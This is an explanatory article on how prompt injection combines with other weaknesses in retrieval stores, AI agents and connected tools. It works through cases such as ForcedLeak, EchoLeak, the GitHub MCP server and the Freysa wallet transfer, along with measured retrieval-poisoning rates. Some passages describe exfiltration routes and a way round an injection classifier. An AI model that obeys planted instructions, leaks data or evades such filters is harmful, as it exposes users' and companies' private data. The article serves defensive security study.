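# How prompt injection combines with other flaws in retrieval stores, AI agents and connected tools

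## What prompt injection is and what an AI application connects it to

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. The operator runs the application, and the user types into it. The application sends the model a prompt, which usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs. An attacker who can write any part of that prompt can try to hide instructions in it.

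The damage depends on what the application does with the model's output. If it only displays answers, a successful injection produces a bad answer. If it can also send mail or run programs, the injection may combine with other weaknesses and let an attacker steal data or run code on a server. Such a sequence is a chain, and each weakness in it is a link that supplies a condition the next one needs. A link can be a software bug, a bad configuration or an excessive permission.

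### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles an older problem with databases. A program that builds an SQL database query by pasting in a visitor's input may run that input as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were assembling prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3 in the same way, by joining strings. In examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before, the developer's part of the prompt requested a French translation, but the text to be translated contained an order to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

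Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's value separately so that the database engine never interprets the value as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and has no separate channel for commands. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C thinks language models may stay confusable, so that developers can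 only lower the likelihood and impact of an attack.

Developers of current models label the parts of the stream with role tags, special markers that identify a passage as system instructions, user text, the model's own reasoning, its reply or the output of a tool. Text tagged as system instructions outranks the user's instructions, and the model is meant to treat tool output as information, never as commands. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates why injections get past these labels.

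The researchers used a role probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations at each token and estimates which role they represent. They trained it on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of the five tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they tested it on text whose tag and style disagreed. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with no tags. It still scored 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags, which showed that the model was identifying the role from the style of the text rather than from the tags.

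For agents, the important case is text that sounds like a user but arrives from a tool. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and relabelled the user-style text as tool output. Across four models, the probes still rated that text 76% to 88% user, and never more than 20% tool. They then planted a fixed command to send out a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command, and some versions included a statement that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the command 2% of the time where the command's user score was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

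That correlation does not establish the cause, since a different wrapping might sway a model for other reasons. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers wrote fake reasoning in the target model's own style and attached it to harmful requests, which the models then often accepted. When they reworded the reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments in the right style succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

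Models do not obey every injected order. In a separate test of agents reading a web page, plain injections succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where the figure was 26%. Adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks by recognising the pattern, but cannot reliably tell where the text came from. Their probes cover only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal explanation remains untested on larger ones. It is slightly more hopeful than David C's view, because if the fault lies in how models learn to represent roles, different training might create a real boundary, though Ye and colleagues list that as an open question.

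### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content the application fetches, such as an email, web page or stored document. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate, who needs no account on the system, hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the job application, and the model does so.

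Indirect injection also changes whose permissions an attacker might use. A user who injects text directly normally has only the access the application already gives them. An outsider whose text reaches someone else's session may be able to use that person's access or the application's own.

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. A Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had coined it four months earlier, as Willison (2025) later acknowledged. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023.

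### A support assistant with nothing connected

Suppose a software company puts an AI assistant on its support desk. The assistant reads incoming tickets, which anyone can open, and searches a vector store of manuals and closed tickets. The sales team's assistant uses the same store. The support assistant also keeps notes between sessions, sends email and runs a local script that produces reports.

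If everything except the tickets is disconnected, the application builds a fresh prompt for each ticket from the company's instructions and the customer's text, and returns the model's answer to that customer. Suppose an attacker submits a ticket that orders the model to promise a full refund. If the injection works, the model promises the refund, but only the attacker reads the promise, and the injected text doesn't carry over to the next ticket's prompt.

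So the injection changes one reply, which can still be a nuisance. Willison showed that an injected order could make GPT-3 print the developer's instructions, which a company may want to keep private. He also described a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work. People soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president, which embarrassed the startup, but the bot could only post text.

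### How a retrieval pipeline works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a document collection and adding the best matches to the model's input before it answers. Developers use it because the model was not trained on a company's private documents, and the whole collection rarely fits in one prompt. The first three steps below run whenever somebody adds a document, and the other two run when a ticket arrives.

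1. The software splits each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long.
2. A second, smaller model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
3. The application saves the embeddings with their source texts in a vector store, a database that returns the entries nearest to a query.
4. The same embedding model converts the customer's question into numbers, and the store looks for the nearest chunks.
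5. The application pastes the text of the top few matches into the prompt beside the ticket, and the language model writes its answer.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of nearness. For a question with embedding *q* and a chunk with embedding *d*, it is (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a question about a late refund becomes (0.8, 0.6), a chunk of the refund policy (0.6, 0.8) and a chunk of a printer manual (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. That gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the refund policy and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the printer manual, so the store returns the refund policy.

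A chunk's author doesn't affect that calculation. A store can hold labels for author or department, but an application can filter on them only if a developer builds the filter. Without it, a chunk from a stranger's closed ticket is ranked the same way as one from the official manual. If it ranks high enough, step five puts it into the same stream as the company's instructions. Greshake and colleagues were referring to this step when they wrote that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

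### One turn of an agent loop

A model without tools can only advise. It suggests a list of steps, and a person carries them out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool is a function the model can ask the application to run, such as one that sends mail, queries a database or executes code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that keeps state over several turns, plans a series of actions and changes its surroundings through tools or other agents. The agent loop is the cycle in which a model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result returns to the model's input.

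Suppose a customer writes that a refund has not arrived. The application combines the company's instructions, a description of each available tool, the assistant's notes and the ticket into one input for the model. The model produces text, in this case a request in a fixed format that gives the name of the search tool and the words to look up. The application's software reads the request, applies whatever checks the developer wrote, runs the search and adds the result to the input, tagged as tool output. In the next turn, the model runs on the longer input and either requests another tool or writes the final reply, which ends the loop.

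The model only produces text. Ordinary software acts on that text, using passwords and access keys that belong to the application or the user. That software can block a request if someone has written a rule against it.

The model also retains nothing from one call to the next. The application stores the assistant's notes as text and pastes them into later prompts, so information from Monday's session can influence Thursday's. If injected instructions get into the notes, they may survive beyond the session in which they arrived, which is called persistence.

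### Model Context Protocol servers

Developers used to write a separate connection for each tool. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a shared way to connect AI applications with outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or ready-made prompts to any application that supports the protocol. It can run on the user's machine or as a remote service. For example, the support assistant could run its report script through a local server and send mail through a remote one.

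The application is the host. It creates a client for each server, and each client communicates only with that server. To call a tool, the client sends a short message with the tool's name and arguments. In an example from the maintainers' announcement of the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the tool is "search" and the argument is "otters". Every request has been self-contained since that version, dated July 28, 2026. The maintainers report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits.

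According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the history and enforces these boundaries. This separates the programs, but the host also combines context from all its clients for the model. Text from one server can therefore appear in the same prompt as another server's tools, where only the model's unreliable ability to distinguish roles keeps them apart. A draft of the protocol's specification says a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it lets each developer decide how to design that check.

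With everything connected, the support assistant looks like this:

| Connection | What it adds to the model's input | What the model's output can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Text from anyone | A reply to the sender |
| Shared vector store | Chunks of manuals and closed tickets | Further searches |
| Notes | Text from earlier sessions | Text that returns in later sessions |
| Mail tool | Delivery results | A message to an address the model supplies |
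| Report script | The script's output | A program running on the company's machine |

An attacker could use the mail tool for exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to a place the attacker can read. The report script could allow remote code execution, which means running code of the attacker's choosing on someone else's machine over a network. Because the script produces one fixed report, this would require a further flaw, such as treating part of its input as a command.

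### How the security field names and scores flaws

A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and it lets vendors, researchers and customers confirm they are discussing the same flaw. A bug in the report script could receive one if the script were a published product.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation for incident response teams, owns and manages it. The bands in CERT/CC's *CVSS Qualitative Severity Rating Scale* are low from 0.1 to 3.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9 and critical from 9.0 to 10.0. A score of 0.0 has no severity rating. In older records scored under CVSS version 2, "high" runs from 7.0 to 10.0 because the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has no critical band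 for that version.

CVSS normally rates one vulnerability at a time, with separate guidance for flaws that an attacker uses together. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on application security, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. It starts with a CVSS score and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities.

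## What makes an injection part of a chain

An injection is part of a chain when it creates a condition that another weakness needs, or depends on a condition that another weakness creates. For example, an injection in a support ticket might make the assistant look up another customer's record and email it using a tool that accepts any address. The injection makes the assistant write the message, and the mail tool's excessive permission lets the assistant send it to any address. A ticket that only makes the assistant promise a refund doesn't form a chain.

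Let *A* be the set of everything the attacker has or can do at a given moment. Each link has a set of preconditions *P* and a set of results *R*. The attacker can use a link only if *A* contains all of *P*, and using it adds *R* to *A*. A chain is a sequence of at least two links that ends with the attacker's goal in *A* and would not reach that goal if any one link were removed. A link can draw on the results of any earlier link, not only the one just before it.

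Ordinary product functions can also move an attack forward. For example, an employee's question may bring an attacker's text from a database into a prompt. The question is a step in the attack but not a link in the chain, because asking a question is not a weakness. The removal test applies to one chain at a time. A system with two open exits has two chains, and closing one exit stops only one of them.

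### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work inside its customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a sales team keeps records of customers and leads (possible customers). In July 2025, researchers at the security company Noma Security found a way to steal leads' details through Agentforce and named the attack ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of their full report on a security forum.

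The attack started with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that copies entries from a public web form into the CRM. The name, company and email fields accepted 40 or 80 characters, too few for a set of instructions, but the description field accepted 42,000. The researchers submitted a lead with instructions in that field. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer its questions and draft an email with the results. Agentforce retrieved the record, and the model followed the instructions in it along with the employee's request.

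Those instructions were to get the email addresses of the leads in the database and end the reply with a preview image whose web address contained them. To display an image, a browser requests it from the server named in the image's web address, so the request sent the stolen email addresses to that server.

Salesforce defended against this with a Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser which domains a page may load images from. But one domain on the list had expired. The researchers bought it for $5 and set up a server that recorded incoming requests.

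| Link | What it needed | What it supplied | What it could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form field that accepted long, unfiltered text | A public form | The attacker's text in the CRM | Store a strange-looking lead |
| Model that followed instructions in a record | That text, and an employee's question about the lead | Control over the agent's queries and reply | Give the employee a wrong or odd answer |
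| Agent with few limits on what it would look up | Control over its queries | Other leads' addresses in the reply | Answer an employee's questions too freely |
| Lapsed domain that browsers still trusted | $5, and a reply with an image address in it | Delivery of the data to the attacker | Receive requests from any page that already used the domain |

The first two columns come from the report, while the last is largely an inference from how each part works. The researchers did test the third link separately, by asking Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. It answered, which they took as a sign that it was not limited to sales work.

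They also wrote that exfiltration would have been impossible without the lapsed domain. That's probably a little too strong. The employee's request in their test also asked for a draft email to the lead. The domain let the data out without the employee sending that draft, but an employee who sent it without reading it might have delivered the same data.

The researchers did all of this in their own set-up and reported no theft from real customers. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) says that only organisations using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on were vulnerable. Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by September 8 Salesforce had regained control of the domain and begun to block agents from sending output to web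 addresses outside a trusted list. Both repairs closed the route by which data could leave, but neither stops a model from following instructions it finds in a lead.

### Whether an injection is minor on its own

ForcedLeak seems to support the argument that prompt injection is minor on its own. The argument is that an injection changes only the text a model produces, which does no harm until something acts on it. The severity of an attack would then depend on the system around the model, and a security team should rate that system's tools and permissions instead of the injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) accepts part of this reasoning, judging that an application open to injection carries less risk if it offers the attacker no memory, no route to other systems and no powerful actions.

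The first premise holds for the agents described so far, since a model's request to use a tool is also text. The second is true only if "something" includes the person reading the output. David C's CV-scoring system can do damage without a tool, because a recruiter who trusts a manipulated score interviews the wrong candidate.

Displaying text can also be an action. In ForcedLeak, the agent only had to write a reply, and the browser sent the data while rendering the page. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists images, API calls and links for the user to click as ways to send out stolen data. So a developer who says an assistant "only shows answers" still has to check how the page renders them.

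With those corrections, the conclusion mostly follows. The same injected text could be a nuisance in one product and a data breach in another, depending on how the products are built. A team still can't assume it is safe to ignore injection until it finds a second flaw. If nobody can fully prevent injection, every capability within the model's reach is already exposed to anyone who can get text into the prompt. David C puts the impact at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

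That is a sensible upper limit on the damage to design for, but not a forecast. An attacker still needs a way to get text into the prompt and a model that complies, and most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested almost always resisted plain injections. Ordinary software may also block the resulting request. The argument and the reply are therefore compatible. Severity is a property of the system, and injection is a condition that its designers should assume an attacker can meet.

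Part of the disagreement may come from the term "prompt injection". Willison observes that many people take it to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking. Developers who believe this treat prompt injection as the model vendor's problem and overlook the mixture of trusted and untrusted text in their own applications.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

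The name "prompt injection" also encourages people to confuse it with SQL injection. David C has noticed that many engineers with web security experience assume the two are the same kind of problem, which he considers dangerous because it leads them to expect the same kind of fix.

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. David C gives parameterised queries and some ARM processors as examples of separation. The processors tag regions of memory by purpose and prevent them from being mixed. For language models, detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to add a similar separation afterwards. Lists of forbidden phrases are even weaker, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

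He therefore advises designers to use ordinary, predictable software to limit what the application can do, and to avoid using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, the model's privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the support assistant would lose its mail tool while reading a stranger's ticket. Agentforce would have lost its access to other leads, because the stranger who filled in the form had no such access.

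Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison, partly for a different reason. They argue that SQL injection usually damages only the database, while prompt injection can reach everything the application can. This difference is less clear than they suggest, since David C notes that SQL injection can also let an attacker run code as the database server. The difference in remedy is better supported, as is their point that a model, unlike a database, may respond differently to the same input each time. A chain that includes a prompt injection can therefore fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, with no change to the software.

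### Cases at the edge of the definition

**No component has a bug.** Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. His example is the MCP server of the code-hosting site GitHub, which had all three through functions that worked as its developers intended. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and so put private material where an attacker could see it.

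This is a chain only because the definition used here counts an excessive permission, as well as a bug, as a link. An agent that works on private code has to read it, but David C quotes a usable rule under which that permission is excessive while a stranger's text is in the prompt. The two links are then the model's tendency to follow instructions in that text and the access it keeps while processing them.

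The drawback is that many useful agents qualify, including almost any assistant that both reads and sends email. Willison accepts this and advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, because a vendor cannot fix a combination that the user created. He was still applying the same label to new cases in 2026.

ForcedLeak also fits the trifecta, but it depended on a mistake. Salesforce's image rule would have closed the outward channel, and Willison (2025) attributes its failure to an expired domain left on its list of allowed domains. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An injected order to delete records needs untrusted content and a delete function, but not private data or an outward channel.

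**Every tool call can be harmless by itself**, as the GitHub case also shows. Reading an issue, opening a private file and proposing a change are all routine for a coding agent, and a check that looks at one call at a time would approve each of them. The harm comes from moving text from a private place to a public one. The second link is the lack of a rule about where data may go once the model has read it.

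The same calls can also do harm without an attacker. If the support assistant confuses two customers and mails one of them the other's address, the company has a privacy breach. This is an accident rather than a chain because nobody supplied the condition for it, although the same rule might prevent both.

**The user injects only into their own session.** The user gains nothing if a chatbot only recites text they could already read, but the injection can do harm if it gives them a power that only the agent held. Brodt and colleagues recount that in November 2024 a user of the Freysa AI agent posed as an administrator and persuaded it to transfer about $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. According to their notes, attempt number 482 succeeded. The user never entered anyone else's session, but the injection and the agent's authority to pay out on its own judgement formed a two-link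 chain.

The definition therefore has to depend on what the attacker gains, not on whose session it is. How the injected text reaches the session can also matter. In Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot from January 2026, the text was inside a web link. Someone who clicked their own link would affect only their own session, but when a victim clicks it, the text runs with the victim's access.

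**Ordinary bugs lead to the same result without an injection.** An attacker might use one software flaw to log in and another to run code on a server that hosts a language model. That is a chain, but it doesn't involve prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues also exclude exploits that never go through the model.

A flaw that involves no injection can expose the same material as an injection chain. A comment on GCVE, a vulnerability database, describes a memory leak in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Researchers at Cyera found that anyone who could reach an affected server could read its memory without logging in, and that the memory included users' prompts and the developer's instructions. They estimated that the leak might affect 300,000 servers. It was a single flaw with no injection, so it meets neither part of the definition, and defences against injection would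 not have stopped it.

An attack can also begin with an injection and continue without the model. In two of the cases that Brodt and colleagues describe, against Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and the coding agent Devin, an injection got the agent to run a program, and conventional malware then kept control of the machine. These attacks are injection chains because the later steps depended on the injection.

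### The seven stages of promptware

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages from first contact to final damage. Lockheed Martin published the best-known version in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapt it to attacks they call promptware, meaning prompts that behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. It has seven stages:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text enters the prompt, either directly or in content that the application fetches.
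2. **Privilege escalation.** The text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse. "Privilege" here means the model's willingness to act, not the rights of a user account, and Brodt and colleagues equate this stage with jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The injected instructions make the model find out which files, tools and stores the application can reach. In a conventional attack this happens before the break-in.
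4. **Persistence.** The instructions survive the session. They may wait in an email or document until a search retrieves it, or sit in the product's memory and return in every conversation.
5. **Command and control.** The attacker sends new instructions over time. This needs persistence and an application that fetches content from the internet.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
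7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker steals data, moves money, operates a device or runs code.

An attack can skip stages or combine them. One attack on Google Assistant, which began with a calendar invitation, used five stages, without reconnaissance or command and control. When the user asked about their calendar, the invitation's text entered the prompt (initial access) and made the model take on a new role, opening links (privilege escalation). The text stayed in the calendar and could return with later queries (persistence). When the user next typed a word such as "thanks", the assistant launched Zoom, a separate application (lateral movement), and streamed video of the user (action on objective).

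Stages describe what an attacker achieves, while links are the weaknesses that make it possible. Brodt and colleagues give ForcedLeak four stages: the web form, the overriding of the agent's instructions, persistence in the CRM and the theft. The lapsed domain has no stage of its own, although Noma's researchers considered it essential. The number of stages therefore roughly shows how far an attack went, but not how many flaws it relied on, and a defender who mapped only the stages could miss the flaw that is easiest to fix.

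### The table of 36 incidents and studies

Brodt and colleagues applied the model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They report in the abstract that at least 21 of these crossed four or more stages, but in the introduction they report at least 15. A recount of the rows in the paper's second version, from February 2026, gives 22. The introduction's figure matches the subtotal for 2025 and 2026.

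| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

No case reached six stages. Persistence appears in 17 rows, lateral movement in 11, command and control in two, and reconnaissance in one.

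The total depends on some generous classifications. Automatic retrieval or automatic tool use is listed as privilege escalation for EchoLeak, GeminiJack and an attack that smuggled data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in invisible characters. Neither obviously involves a model doing something it would normally refuse. Without that stage, each of the three attacks would have three stages and the total would drop to 19. Reprompt's persistence is also doubtful, because Brodt and colleagues define persistence as survival across sessions and Reprompt's lasted for only one. Reprompt is also one of their two examples of command and control, which they say requires persistence.

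They conclude that attacks have steadily covered more of the kill chain. The average number of stages rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period. But the 2023 average is based on only three cases, and the increase after 2024 is small. The share of cases with at least four stages rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the last period, and two more long attacks in 2024 would have erased that difference.

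The table shows that researchers have made long attacks work against widely used products. It can't show how often criminals use them, because most rows, including ForcedLeak, are demonstrations by researchers. It also can't show how often the attacks succeed, because people who publish a working attack rarely list their failed attempts.

The sample also reflects what a small group of people chose to study. Twelve of the 36 rows cite the work of one researcher, Johann Rehberger. Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the promptware paper, also co-wrote the work behind three of the nine five-stage attacks, including the email worm Morris II. Someone who thinks in terms of kill chains may well build demonstrations that cover more stages. Brodt and colleagues also note that applications gained permissions and capabilities over the same years. An injection can't persist in a product without memory, so chains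 may have grown longer more because applications added features than because attackers improved.

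## How injected text reaches and uses a retrieval store

A retrieval store can carry an attacker's text into a prompt, and it can also supply the data the attacker wants to steal. Discussions of RAG security often conflate these problems with false facts in the store and the recovery of text from stolen embeddings, but the four differ in the access an attacker needs and in the defenses that stop them.

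| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planting instructions | A way to add text that the store indexes, such as a ticket, email or web form | The model follows the attacker's instructions in someone else's session |
| Planting false facts | A way to add text that the store indexes | The model repeats a wrong answer |
| Reading other people's documents | A way to query the store, either as a user or through text injected into a user's session | The attacker gets passages they have no right to see |
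| Recovering text from embeddings | A copy of the embeddings, plus either use of the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings | The attacker gets some or all of the original text |

Planting instructions in a retrieval store is always prompt injection, but planting false facts may not be. Suppose an attacker plants a passage that gives the refund period as 90 days instead of 30. The attack works if the model treats the passage as accurate, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could repeat the error. An attacker can also read other people's documents without injection if the store doesn't check permissions, and can recover text from embeddings without using the application's language model.

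An injection can also use a store that contains no hostile text. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a web search tool and an internal knowledge base that held a secret about a fictional project. They hid instructions in a web page as white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the instructions directed the agent to look up the secret and include it in the address of a second web request. The researchers report that well-known forms of injection still succeeded. But they sent the agent straight to the hostile page, whereas a real attacker would have to get the agent to find it.

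### The retrieval condition

Planted text has no effect until a search returns it. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* makes the same point about ordinary databases, where hostile text stored in a table row does nothing unless an agent reads it.

The store ranks passages by their cosine similarity to the query and returns the *k* highest-scoring ones. A planted passage therefore reaches the model only if it scores higher than the *k*-th best legitimate passage.

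Suppose *k* is 3, the legitimate passages score 0.82, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.70, and the planted passage scores 0.76. The planted passage displaces the one at 0.74, so the prompt contains the passages at 0.82, 0.79 and 0.76. If the planted passage had scored 0.73, it would not have entered the prompt.

Filling the prompt with planted passages is harder than getting one in, because the *j*-th best planted passage has to outscore the (*k* − *j* + 1)-th best legitimate one. In the example, a second planted passage would need a score above 0.79, and a third would need one above 0.82.

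The attacker usually can't choose the question or see the passages competing with the planted ones. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested attacks on the original and expanded versions of Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions. In the original, most searches returned only one correct passage among the top five, which left room for planted ones. The attacks succeeded less often in the expanded versions, where searches returned more correct passages with higher similarity to the question.

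Once a passage is in the prompt, it still has to influence the model's output. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) therefore reports both how often a planted document enters the top five results and how often the attack works once it has. If an attack can't work without retrieval, its overall success rate is the product of the two. For example, if a document enters 80% of prompts and the attack works in half of those, the overall success rate is 40%.

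### When the application checks access rights

The support assistant and the sales team's assistant share a store, so it may hold documents that support staff shouldn't read. Suppose the passages at 0.82 and 0.79 come from sales contracts that support staff aren't allowed to read, and the other two legitimate passages come from manuals. The planted passage, at 0.76, comes from a closed ticket that support staff may read. The application could check a support employee's access rights before the search, after it or not at all.

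| Access check | Passages that reach the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | Contract (0.82), contract (0.79), planted ticket (0.76) |
| After the search | Planted ticket (0.76) |
| Before the search | Planted ticket (0.76), manual (0.74), manual (0.70) |

With no check, the prompt contains both the attacker's instructions and the confidential contracts. A check after the search removes the contracts, but the search has already returned its limit of three results, so the planted ticket is the only passage left. A check before the search keeps the contracts out and gives the model two genuine passages.

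Checking the reader's permissions first is the best of these options, but it can help a planted passage get in. If the planted ticket scored only 0.72, an unfiltered search would return the two contracts and the better manual passage instead. Once the application excludes the contracts, only two legitimate passages compete for the three places, so the ticket gets in. This check protects confidential documents but doesn't verify who wrote the remaining passages.

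Many online services host several customer organisations, called tenants, on one system. If their documents share a vector store and a search omits the tenant filter, a question from one company can return another company's passages because they are the nearest match. This cross-tenant leakage can happen without an attacker. A passage planted in one tenant's documents could also enter another tenant's prompts.

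### How many planted passages an attacker needs

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack that uses passages written to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. Its published set-up used several passages per question. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that a more realistic attacker can edit one public paragraph or one entry in a company's knowledge base, but can't reliably control several documents at once. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question.

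Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured the difference in *Prevented is Not Protected*, using 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several documents. They retrieved five passages for each question. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a store of building regulations with two groups of 75 questions.

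| Test | Success with one planted passage | Success with five |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 60% | 96% |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 80% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B | 64% | 92% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 72% | 98% |
| Building regulations, first group | 16% | 22% |
| Building regulations, second group | 11% | 27% |

The large gap between the tests comes partly from their different definitions of success. Dahal and Xiong's figures in the table count any answer that contains the attacker's text, including answers that reject it. On HotpotQA, 17% of Llama's answers contained that text without an attack. When another model judged whether the answers endorsed the false claim, Llama's one-passage rates fell from 60% to 35% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 42% on Natural Questions.

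The building-regulation test used a stricter measure, which required the attacker's value to replace the correct one. With one planted passage, the answers in the first group always cited it, so retrieval wasn't the obstacle. But they cited four to five references on average, so the model had other evidence to use. With five planted passages, the correct value disappeared from about 60% of answers, but the attacker's value replaced it in only about a quarter, so it is easier for an attacker to spoil answers than to get a particular false value repeated.

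Extra passages probably help the attacker by giving more chances to sway the model and leaving less room for correct information. They rarely work by supporting one another. When Dahal and Xiong reran the successful five-passage attacks on Llama with one planted passage at a time, at least one passage was enough by itself in all 96 HotpotQA cases and 91 of 92 Natural Questions cases.

Planting more passages also makes some detectors useless. Two detectors that looked for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when one passage was planted. With five, they caught none of 96, because the planted passages filled most of the results and no longer stood out.

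In other tests, the benefit of adding more passages levelled off. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule appeared in the results for about 85% of prompts. That rule made up 1.6% of the store, which implies a store of only about 60 rules, so it had few competitors. The effect stopped growing when about 7.7% of the rules were planted. *RAG Safety* (2025), which tested stores that hold facts as linked triples instead of passages, found little further gain beyond four planted triples per false answer.

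These rates apply only to false facts, not to instructions. An injected instruction has to meet the same retrieval condition, but the model must then follow it rather than just treat it as true.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs privately reported that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack chain (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. An outsider who can't query Copilot can still add text to a mailbox it searches by sending an email.

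Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers bypassed it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning an AI.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email for questions the researchers couldn't predict. They wrote one long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. A store that splits documents into chunks would give each section its own embedding, so the email could match questions on many subjects. The researchers didn't know whether Copilot used a vector store, but it retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate.

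When the employee asked about one of those subjects, Copilot placed the email in the same prompt as the employee's private material. The email contained instructions to take the most sensitive information from that prompt and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from an untrusted source made the model use data that the text's author had no right to see.

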